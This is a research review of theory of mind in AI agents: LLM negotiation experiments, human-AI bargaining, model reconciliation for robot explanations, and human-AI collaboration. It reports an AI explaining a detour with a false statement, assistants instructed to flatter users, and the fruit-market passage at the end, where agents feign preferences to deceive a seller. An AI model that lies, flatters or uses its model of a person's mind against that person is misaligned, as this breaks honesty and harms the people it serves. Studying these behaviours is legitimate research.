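Agents in a negotiation need to know what the other side wants, which it may have reason to hide, while agents in a household task mostly need to know what their partners have seen. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up 160 negotiations between language models in which the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among five issues. Each issue had five possible settings, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a computer to score them all. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, which made a trade possible. The two sides wanted opposite things on a third issue, and a fourth hardly mattered to either. On the fifth, called the compatible issue, both wanted the same thing. In a tenancy, for example, the landlord and the tenant might disagree about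 the rent but both prefer an early moving date.

The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues compared their deals with what a random choice among all the deals acceptable to both sides would give:

| Result | The agents' deals | A random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
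| Missed the best setting on the compatible issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents recovered a little of the joint value, but they were no better than chance at spotting the issue they agreed on. Human negotiators also tend to assume that their interests conflict where they don't. Deception wasn't the main cause of the loss, because agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6% of the value and agents told to be truthful lost 19.5%.

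A person represented by one of these agents would have trouble noticing the loss, because the transcripts are polite, both sides make concessions, and nearly every conversation ends in a deal.

To find out what the agents had learned about each other, the researchers gave a language model the finished transcripts and asked it about the other side. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue as compatible 36.9% of the time, and its estimate of the partner's reservation value was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. An agent that relied on such an estimate would often misjudge whether a deal was possible. The model's stated confidence did not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it had it wrong.

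### Projection

Some of the apparent understanding came from projection. Li and colleagues gave the same transcript to a reader that had taken no part in the talks but had payoffs of its own. The reader's payoffs matched those of the negotiator it was reading about in one version and were the opposite in the other. Since the evidence about the negotiator was identical, a reader that relied only on inference would have given the same answer in both.

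The reader named the top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when the payoffs matched and 51.6% when they were opposite. In the matching version, a reader could get the right answer just by reporting its own priorities. This resembles Premack and Woodruff's test for projection, except that the researchers here varied the predictor rather than the person whose behaviour it had to explain.

A reader with its ordinary payoffs was right 53.8% of the time, so most of the 15-point difference came from matching payoffs raising the score, and opposite payoffs lowered it only slightly. A test that pairs models with partners who want the same things will therefore overstate how well the models understand people.

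Other irrelevant changes had smaller effects. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firm tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%, perhaps because a firm statement makes a priority clearer. Calling the partner senior instead of junior made no difference to accuracy about the top priority, but it raised the estimated reservation value by 1.1 points.

The researchers also asked each agent a second-order question, what its partner believed about the agent's own priorities. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than they track the partner's mental state. That may be right, but a single model answered all the questions for both sides. It was therefore predicting its own answer to the same transcript,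 which probably made the task easier.

The study's other main weakness is that it doesn't name the two model families that negotiated, so readers can't tell how current the results are. It also doesn't show whether modeling the partner better would have led to better deals. Pairs that modeled each other more accurately captured the compatible issue more often (26.7% against 18.8%), but they lost nearly as much value overall (20.0% against 21.3%).

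### Giving an agent the other side's priorities

A more direct way to test the value of a partner model is to give an agent information about the other side before the talks begin. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, with a buyer and a seller that both ran on the language model Qwen3-235B and negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, delivery date and warranty. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible, along with instructions to use the list for its own benefit, for example by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed.

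Each version ran 100 times. In the table, 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| The buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| The seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller got slightly worse deals than before and more often failed to reach a deal. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's result by 0.07 and did not improve the seller's.

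In their written reasoning, the agents stated the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. One buyer noted before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan. This is weak evidence of theory of mind in informed agents, because they only had to repeat the list they were given. But uninformed agents, which had to infer the priorities from the conversation, also did better than chance.

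Cosentino and colleagues then looked at what happened each time an agent changed its offer. They measured how far the change moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. For each one, d is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if less, and Δ is the change in the offer. A second measure shows what the agent gained on its own K most important terms:

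g = (1/K) × Σ s × Δ

where s is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Say a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value for the buyer's old car. Knowing that the buyer wants a lower price, the seller cuts the price by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gives c = 0.1 and g = ½ × (−0.1) = −0.05, so the seller has made a concession and got nothing in return. If it had also lowered the trade-in value by 0.3, g would have been ½ × (−0.1 + 0.3) = 0.1, and the seller would have gained more than it gave up.

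A good negotiator would keep g above zero when making concessions. For Qwen3-235B, g was usually near zero or negative. In talks where only one side had information, the informed side got the least in return for its concessions. Sellers often gave up their preferred car model or interior without getting a higher price. The final price was much more closely tied to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

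The researchers tried to fix this by requiring each agent to write a trade plan before every offer, naming something it would concede, something it wanted in return, and the package combining them. When both agents had information, the share of talks without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The individual plans were sensible, but they often conflicted. In one case, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied with a plan that included accessories but put the trade-in back at $5,000.

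Whether these agents performed badly depends on whose side one is on. A person buying a car would do better with an informed Qwen seller than with an uninformed one, while the dealer would do worse. When both sides had the information, their combined result rose from 1.096 to 1.148. The models may give way partly because their instructions told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. But buyers had the same instructions and gave way less.

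### Results from stronger models

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models haggled over a single price with a program whose reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. A separate language model put the program's moves into words but did not influence them. Each model played 1,800 games, including some in which no acceptable price existed.

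Every model except the much weaker GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and almost none agreed to a price when no deal was possible. The models differed much more in the share of the available gain they won. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%, Claude Opus 4.7 66%, GPT-5.5 61% and GPT-4o mini 19%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining way to its limit with every offer won 39%.

To find out what held the models back, the researchers replayed games with better information. In one version, the model received the exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, given everything the opponent had done so far. In another, it received the traits themselves. The gap between a model's normal result and that of a near-optimal reference strategy then splits into three parts:

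reference − normal = (probabilities − normal) + (traits − probabilities) + (reference − traits)

Each term is the average result under that condition. A large first part would mean the model was bad at inference, since perfect inference would improve its result. A large second part would mean it did badly because of the uncertainty that remains after perfect inference. The last part is what the model still loses when it knows everything.

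Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap. Giving it the true traits more than closed the rest, which is possible because the reference strategy is an approximation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the exact probabilities closed 18% of the gap, the true traits closed 53%, and 29% remained. For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap remained even with full information.

So the stronger models can use what they know about the other side, at least when they know it for certain and are negotiating over only one issue. The contrast with the car sale makes sense, because an agent that knows a seller's lowest price only has to hold out for something close to it, while an agent with ranked wishes across ten terms has to find trades and remember over many turns what it is still owed.

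The models were much worse at using hints. All 13 won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when the opponent's wording carried real clues about its stance than when the wording was neutral. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. The leading models' estimates of the opponent also did not become more accurate over the ten rounds of a game. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates, but nine other models bargained about as well or better.

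*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off. The failures that Li and colleagues and Cosentino and colleagues describe may therefore be smaller in newer models. More capable models have come out even since Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

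### Estimating preferences separately

Another remedy is to track preferences outside the language model. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), six agents running on GPT-4.1 negotiated plans for a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible plans were acceptable to all six agents.

In their method, a separate program keeps a list of hypotheses about what each party wants. After every turn, it revises the probability of each hypothesis *h* with Bayes' rule:

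P(h | offer, statement) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(statement | h) × P(h)

The language model only translates a party's remarks into a standard form, such as "considers this issue important". The program then calculates how likely such a remark would be under each hypothesis. Suppose that under one hypothesis the environment makes up 50% of what a party cares about, and under another it makes up 20%. If both start equally likely and the party stresses the environment, the probability of the first rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

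The researchers ran each method 500 times. The table shows the results when all six agents used the same method, along with the error in the lead negotiator's estimates:

| How the agents estimated preferences | All six parties agreed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No separate estimates | 37% | – |
| The language model guessed the numbers | 32% | 163 |
| Bayes' rule, from offers only | 56% | 189 |
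| Bayes' rule, from offers and statements | 62% | 159 |

Most of the improvement came from applying Bayes' rule to the offers, and the statements added 6 points. Accuracy alone can't explain the results, because the language model's own guesses were nearly as accurate on average as the best method's but led to the fewest agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did well because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties, so it was less likely to neglect one of them. That doesn't explain why the estimates from offers alone, which had the largest errors, also did well. Perhaps an estimate that changes in a consistent way is more useful to a negotiator than one slightly closer to the truth.

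These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that exact probabilities hardly helped Claude Opus 4.7, but their task was hard for a different reason. With six parties and three suitable plans, their agents had to find a deal that everyone could accept, and a rough idea of each party's wishes rules out most of the bad ones. When a strong model haggles over a price, it closes nearly every possible deal anyway, and the hard part is deciding how long to hold out.

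The method relies on parties meaning what they say, so a party could exaggerate to mislead it. It also worked best when everyone used it. When only the lead negotiator did, all six parties agreed in 46% of the runs. A negotiation between a person and such an agent would be closer to this case.

Neither Bayesian estimates nor trade plans deal with projection directly. Li and colleagues suggest making an agent write down a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own payoffs, but they haven't tested this.

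### People and machines at the same game

All of these negotiations were between machines. People bargain differently, even when their results look similar. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents written for the bargaining game.

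Three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. On each turn, one player proposes a swap and either of the others can accept it. The Bayesian agents infer the other players' values from their decisions. For example, if a player refuses to give three red chips for two green ones, an agent rules out every value of a red chip at which that swap would have been profitable for that player. The agent then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

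The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum possible gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45% across the versions.

People usually proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, and many said afterwards that they wanted to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. These trades committed their chips early, so they couldn't take better offers later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

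Each kind of player played only against its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a person played against GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues think people might learn to push generous models harder, and that repeated dealings with demanding agents could weaken people's own habit of fairness.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can also bargain with each other through AI. A language model can suggest moves, comment on a person's plans, or negotiate in the person's place. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) notes earlier research on each role. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared the three roles in the same chip game, with 243 people in groups of three.

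Each group played three games, with optional help from Gemini 2.5 Flash on every turn. In one game, the model was an adviser that recommended a move, which the player could change. In another, it was a coach that commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third, it was a delegate that made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could not see whether others were using the help.

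Groups without AI gained about 54% of the maximum. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. But when asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned that they stayed in control.

Zhu and colleagues think the players lost much of the benefit by not always following the advice. The players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, they revised their own proposal less than a third of the time and almost never changed their minds about accepting or refusing an offer.

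The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, however. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the groups without AI came from the earlier study by Qian and colleagues. The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to consider the adviser's or the coach's suggestions.

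Players who never used the delegate to make proposals earned about 22% more than players in groups without AI, so the delegate did not appear to profit at their expense. This difference was not significant after correction either, and good bargainers may have been more likely to do without help. Still, it fits the other results, in which language models tended to concede too much.

### The cost of an AI label

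The players in that experiment didn't know who was using AI. Disclosure could change how they treat each other. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found such an effect in a study of 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person.

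In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labeled as human. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labeled as human, but smaller shares accounted for 71% of the difference in earnings. The disadvantage was already present in the opening proposals. When players labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled as AI, who didn't know their own label, made similar offers. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

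People made all the decisions, so the label itself must have caused the difference, not how real AI systems bargain. The experiment can't show why. Players may have expected an AI to accept less, or felt that they owed it less.

Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a person, who would then bear the loss. Godazgar and colleagues expected this to reduce the disadvantage, but the gap was £0.148 per round when the AI represented someone, only slightly less than the £0.160 when it acted for itself. A person who sends an AI to bargain could therefore get better proposals and still end up with less if the others know it is an AI.

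## Disputes that rest on mistaken beliefs about each other

Some disputes between a person and a machine need no bargaining, because both already work towards the same goal. Ana and her car disagree about the bridge only because she doesn't know it is closed, and telling her would end the dispute. A person can also be wrong about the machine itself. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. An operator who thinks these steps are unnecessary and skips them may topple the robot.

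Such disputes end when each side corrects its beliefs about the other. Wang and Goel call this mutual theory of mind, as Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues explain in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026). Person and machine each hold a theory of the other's mind and revise it in response to the other's feedback. The car might tell Ana that the bridge is closed, and she might answer that it reopened an hour ago. Ana then knows why the car chose another road, and the car has a newer report and a reason to give more weight to her knowledge of local traffic.

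### Requests based on a false belief

A machine that does exactly what a person asks can still fail them if the request rests on a mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose program reports a missing package. He asks a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different software environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

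Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or just asked a question. Asking is often the right response, so the 19.1% probably understates how often the agents behaved sensibly.

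The researchers then used a language model to build 390 test cases in which the user is mistaken. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were stock concentrate. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 corrected the assumption and recommended another way to prepare the paste. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored, averaged over the four subject areas:

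| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The request | 24 |
| The request and an instruction to reason step by step | 26 |
| The request and an instruction to infer the user's beliefs and background first | 37 |
| The same, with 5 turns of earlier conversation | 60 |
| The same, with 10 turns | 68 |

Reasoning about the user helped models more than reasoning in general. Scores fell when models were given a different user's beliefs and background, so what the models believed about the user seems to matter, not just the extra reasoning. The earlier conversation made the biggest difference, although it was tested only with the instruction to infer beliefs. But Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with that instruction on questions about personal preferences.

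Because the user is wrong in every case, the test would not penalize a model that treated every instruction as a likely mistake. Such a model would be tiresome for the many programmers whose instructions are fine.

A model can also fail to account for what the user hasn't seen. *UserHarness* (2026) attributes many theory-of-mind errors to models answering from the full story, a mistake known as the curse of knowledge that three-year-olds also make. The paper's remedy is to have the model write down, before answering, what the user observed, what the user therefore believes and what the user will do.

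### A robot in the long corridor

Sometimes a machine has good reasons for what it does that the person can't see. Suppose Ana works in a hospital and watches on a screen as a robot carries medicine to her ward. When it turns into the long corridor, she thinks it is wasting time, but it has detected boxes blocking the short one.

Model reconciliation is a method for such cases from human-aware planning, the study of machines that take people's expectations into account when they plan. The robot has a model of the task, M_R, which covers the state of the world, its goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Ana judges the robot by her own version of that model, M_H. The robot looks for a plan that is best in M_R and checks whether it is also best in M_H. If it isn't, the robot can do what Ana expects or tell her something that changes her mind. Chakraborti and colleagues define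 a complete explanation as a set of facts E that makes the robot's plan π the best one by Ana's own reckoning:

cost of π in (M_H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M_H + E)

The ideal explanation is the smallest such set. A program can find it by changing Ana's model one fact at a time until the condition holds.

With two corridors, "the short one is blocked" is enough. A third corridor makes the case more interesting. Say the robot could push through the boxes slowly, and the middle corridor has a wet floor on which it has to crawl:

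| Route | Time on Ana's map | Time on the robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 30 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Middle corridor | 50 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Long corridor | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |

If the robot mentions only the boxes, Ana will expect it to take the middle corridor. If it mentions only the wet floor, she will expect the short one. It has to mention both. It doesn't have to tell her that a lift is out of order, because that doesn't affect the comparison. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example, in which a rescue robot must tell its commander that one passage is blocked and that another, which the commander thinks is on fire, is clear.

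Talking has a cost too, for instance when the radio link is poor. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, therefore let the robot choose the plan and the explanation together. It minimises

number of facts + α × (cost of the chosen plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

subject to the chosen plan being the best one in the person's corrected model. Both costs are the robot's own estimates, and α sets how many facts it is worth stating to save one unit of cost. In the hospital the totals are:

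| Plan | α = 0.02 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, say nothing | **1.0** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle corridor, mention the boxes | 1.4 | **1.8** | 3.0 |
| Long corridor, mention both | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

A robot penalized heavily for talking pushes through the boxes, while one penalized heavily for delay explains itself and takes the long way round. The formula leaves out Ana's effort in listening and any puzzlement about why a 30-second trip takes more than two minutes.

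Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a mock search-and-rescue task, in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and corrected a teammate's outdated map to justify a route. The 12 who could say as much as they liked mostly reported every difference between their map and the teammate's. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most found the minimal explanation.

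In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and earned points for judging correctly whether the robot's route was the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. They asked much less often when the robot took the route they expected, though still about a third of the time. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one fact. Plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the best plans. The robot knew exactly what each commander believed because the researchers had drawn the participants' maps. A hospital robot would have to infer people's beliefs, and would sometimes explain the wrong thing.

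### When the smallest fact is not enough

Several explanations can be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A robot can also explain itself through its actions, which Sreedharan and colleagues let it choose partly for what they reveal. It might drive up to the boxes and let Ana see them on its camera. This takes longer but gives her evidence as well as the robot's claim. The robot would need to choose its movements carefully, since the cleaning robot at the airport confused people by how it moved.

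The shortest explanation may also be false. If the short and middle corridors led to the same door, the robot could explain the detour with one false statement, "that door is locked", instead of two true ones. The original method rules this out because it can only move the person's model towards the robot's. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about such lies in a rescue scenario. About 60% of those who imagined lying to a robot approved of it. When the listener was human, approval fell once participants learned that the listener would find out.

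A harder problem arises when the robot is wrong. If somebody cleared the boxes ten minutes ago, basic model reconciliation would spread the robot's mistake to Ana. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a different approach, in which the person adds constraints by asking questions. Ana could ask, "Why not the short corridor?" The robot would then work out a plan that uses it and show her how that plan compares. If it claims the trip would take 130 seconds because of boxes that she can see are gone, she knows what to correct. This is closer to mutual theory of mind because either side can be mistaken.

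An explanation can also reveal that the conflict is real. The models include goals, so the explanation for a detour may be that the robot is also collecting laundry for another ward. Ana would then understand the detour and still object to it. After model reconciliation, she can see that the plan is best for the robot's goal, but that goal may differ from hers.

### What happened when people worked with such machines

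*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested a machine's theory of mind in real time. In the study, 68 people each prepared burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent running on GPT-4o mini. Each participant worked both with an agent that inferred their intentions and with one that didn't. The researchers also compared four messaging arrangements, ranging from no messages to messages in both directions.

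The agent's theory of mind did not significantly improve the team's results, but it helped people understand the agent and made them feel understood. Teams did worst when messages went both ways. Most participants found it a burden to read and write messages while cooking, and they judged the agent mainly by what it did. The hospital robot could face the same problem, since its two true facts might arrive while Ana is treating a patient. Although the model is old by now, a newer one would not remove the shortage of human attention.

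Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, asked whether methods that raise scores on story tests also help in conversation. They tested four such methods on Llama-3.1-8B and three of the four on GPT-4o. Two methods prompted the model, one to take the user's perspective and one to foresee what would happen and reflect on it. The other two trained the model further.

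On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. Across five school and college subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy of 83.2% changed by −0.6 to +0.3 points, and Llama's 71.4% fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In emotional support, GPT-4o's overall rating on one test rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 on that test and 0.40 on another.

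Those conversations were simulated, but Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, who each chose a personal problem, such as a job crisis. They discussed it for three rounds and ranked anonymous replies from the different versions. With GPT-4o, the best method had an average rank of 2.43 and the unmodified model 2.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The design may have hidden some of the benefit, because every version continued from the reply the person had just ranked first. A version that understood the person slightly better each round could therefore build on its own earlier replies only when they had been ranked first.

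These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan and colleagues, who found that the same kind of prompting helped a lot. The most likely reason is that their users all had a false belief that mattered, whereas someone with an algebra problem usually has nothing to hide and can only be wrong about the algebra. This fits Gurney's condition that reasoning about another mind helps only when the two sides have different information.

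The person's own theory of mind may matter more. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying.

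Language models then rated how much each person's messages accounted for the AI's information and abilities. Someone with a high rating might notice that the model doesn't have the answer options and type them in. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not reliably better alone. The model also gave better replies on questions where a person took its perspective more than they usually did. A fixed trait, such as general experience with chatbots, can't easily explain that variation.

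The evidence is correlational. The ratings come from the messages themselves, so a clear message could earn a high rating and a good reply even if its writer never thought about the model's knowledge. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for length, effort and readability, the link between ratings and better replies became stronger, but they accept that they can't establish the cause. Human raters also agreed poorly about what counts as perspective-taking.

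Gong and colleagues' simulations in the five subjects used the same collection of questions. Prompting or training the machine to understand people barely improved the results in these simulations, but people who took the machine's perspective did better. For now, teaching users what a machine has and hasn't seen may therefore prevent more misunderstandings than further improving the machine's model of the user.

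### Tool or teammate

How a person interprets a disagreement with a machine depends on how they see the machine. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of disagreements between people and machines that share a task. People who see a robot as an advanced tool will question its data or method, while those who see it as a teammate may feel that it is being obstructive, taking over their role or failing to respect them.

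| | The person sees a tool | The person sees a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| What they dispute | Evidence and method | Motives, roles and status |
| What they need to trust | Its competence | Its competence and its good faith |
| What should help | Showing the evidence and how the machine weighed it | Talking it through in a way that takes the person's view seriously |

Disputes about method can be quite precise. Suppose Ana and a program rate emails for the risk of fraud by adding up weighted clues:

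risk = w₁ × (false sender address) + w₂ × (spelling mistakes)

Each clue counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Ana gives a fake address a weight of 0.3 and spelling mistakes 0.6, while the program gives them 0.7 and 0.2. An email with spelling mistakes and a genuine address therefore scores 0.6 with Ana and 0.2 with the program. Sharing their weights shows exactly where they differ. Matthews and colleagues mention averaging the weights as one way to compromise, which would give spelling mistakes a weight of 0.4. But Ana and the program share the goal of catching fraud, so past emails are a better guide. If those show that the right weight for spelling mistakes is 0.2, averaging makes the program worse.

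Explaining a decision by its weights won't help someone who feels slighted. If Ana had told the robot to hurry and then saw it turn into the long corridor, she might think it was ignoring her instructions. If she sees the robot as a tool, it can just tell her that the short corridor is blocked. If she sees it as a teammate, it might add that it knows the medicine is urgent and that this is the quickest way left. The agent's rank seems to matter as well. Matthews and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people accepted advice more readily from agents that seemed more human and held a lower rank.

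Their own experiment shows that the wrong way of resolving a dispute can backfire. Participants judged whether street scenes in an immersive simulation contained a threat, and a robot partner disagreed with them most of the time. Some could question the robot and hear its reasons, and some of these also heard its "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. The researchers expected both to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both did harm compared with a single message about how the robot worked or a statement that it meant well.

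Matthews and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the robot seem like a teammate, and that people find a teammate who keeps disagreeing unpleasant but forgive a tool for making mistakes in a difficult setting. It is also plausible, and simpler, that hearing the robot's reasons gave people more to disagree with. Other studies found that inner speech had positive effects in calmer settings, where a physical robot cooperated with people.

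The theory is presented as preliminary, and its weakness is measurement. People are often unaware of which picture of the machine they are using, and existing questionnaires don't distinguish the two pictures well. Until researchers can identify which picture a person holds before a dispute starts, they can explain any failed repair by saying that the person must have held the other.

### Misplaced trust

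A serious objection is that people who see a mind in a machine may trust it when they shouldn't. Yan and colleagues cite research in which people who attribute a mind to an AI system trust it more, and in which people who depend on companion chatbots report harm to their mental health. Matthews and colleagues list overtrust among the ways their proposal can fail, because a person who thinks too highly of a robotic teammate stops questioning it. A dispute then ends without anyone finding out who was right.

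Yan and colleagues studied how such attributions arise by simulating 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. About 34% of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind. Giving the user an anxious need for closeness raised that share by 13 percentage points on average. The assistant's social style did not affect the share, but instructions to flatter and comfort the user made the assistant present itself as having a mind far more often. It is unclear how much of this applies to people, since the effect of the anxious need for closeness ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user.

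The objection is strongest against features that suggest warmth or good intentions. A travel assistant paid by airlines could profess goodwill as easily as an honest one. The kitchen experiment also supports the objection, because people felt better understood by an agent that did not improve their results. Matthews and colleagues want designers to build trust in a machine's good faith where people treat it as a teammate, but that trust is justified only if the machine actually serves the person.

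The objection to encouraging people to attribute minds to machines applies much less to helping them work out what a machine knows. "Attributing a mind" covers both. Yan and colleagues count a question like "What do you think?" as well as a confession the user has made to nobody else. Riedl and Weidmann's successful users did something narrower. They kept track of what the AI could do and what information it had. That kind of attribution can lower trust as well as raise it, whether or not "theory of mind" is the right name for what the machine does. If the hospital robot reports that it last checked the short corridor at 9:40, Ana can rely on that report at 9:41, but at noon she can send someone to look.

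## Using a model of a person's mind against that person

The hospital robot has no reason to mislead Ana, because both of them want the medicine to arrive. The letting agency's software does have one, because every extra euro of rent goes to its client. Theory of mind doesn't ensure that a machine will use what it knows about a person for the benefit of both, as people assume when they hope it will settle conflicts of interest. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* cites an experiment in which children whom researchers had trained in theory of mind learned to deceive other children.

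### A buyer who feigns interest

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, built a tiny market to show how deception can arise between agents that only maximise their own reward. A buyer visits twice. On the first visit, an apple and an orange lie at different distances, and the buyer walks to one of them and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then prices both fruits, and on the second visit the buyer has to buy one. The seller earns the price, and the buyer's total is

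value of first fruit − distance walked + value of second fruit − price paid

The seller knows the distances but not how much the buyer likes each fruit. The values of the two fruits always add up to 10, and so do the distances and the prices.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A naive buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the steps to reach it, which is the orange. The seller then uses inverse planning to infer that the buyer values an orange at 9 or more, since no one else would walk that far for it, and charges 9.

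A buyer who reasons one level deeper works out what the seller will conclude. If it takes the apple instead, the seller learns only that the apple seems to be worth more than 1 to it, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then gets the orange it wanted all along at a much lower price:

| First choice | First visit | Price of the orange | Second visit | Buyer's total | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
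| The orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| The apple | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

(These figures assume that the buyer never slips. The agents in the paper are noisily rational, which makes the pattern less sharp.)

The deeper buyer also tricks the seller in a subtler way. When the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer takes it if it is worth more than 7, but the deeper buyer tends to take it only if it is worth more than about 7.5. The seller therefore underestimates how much this buyer likes apples and sells them too cheaply.

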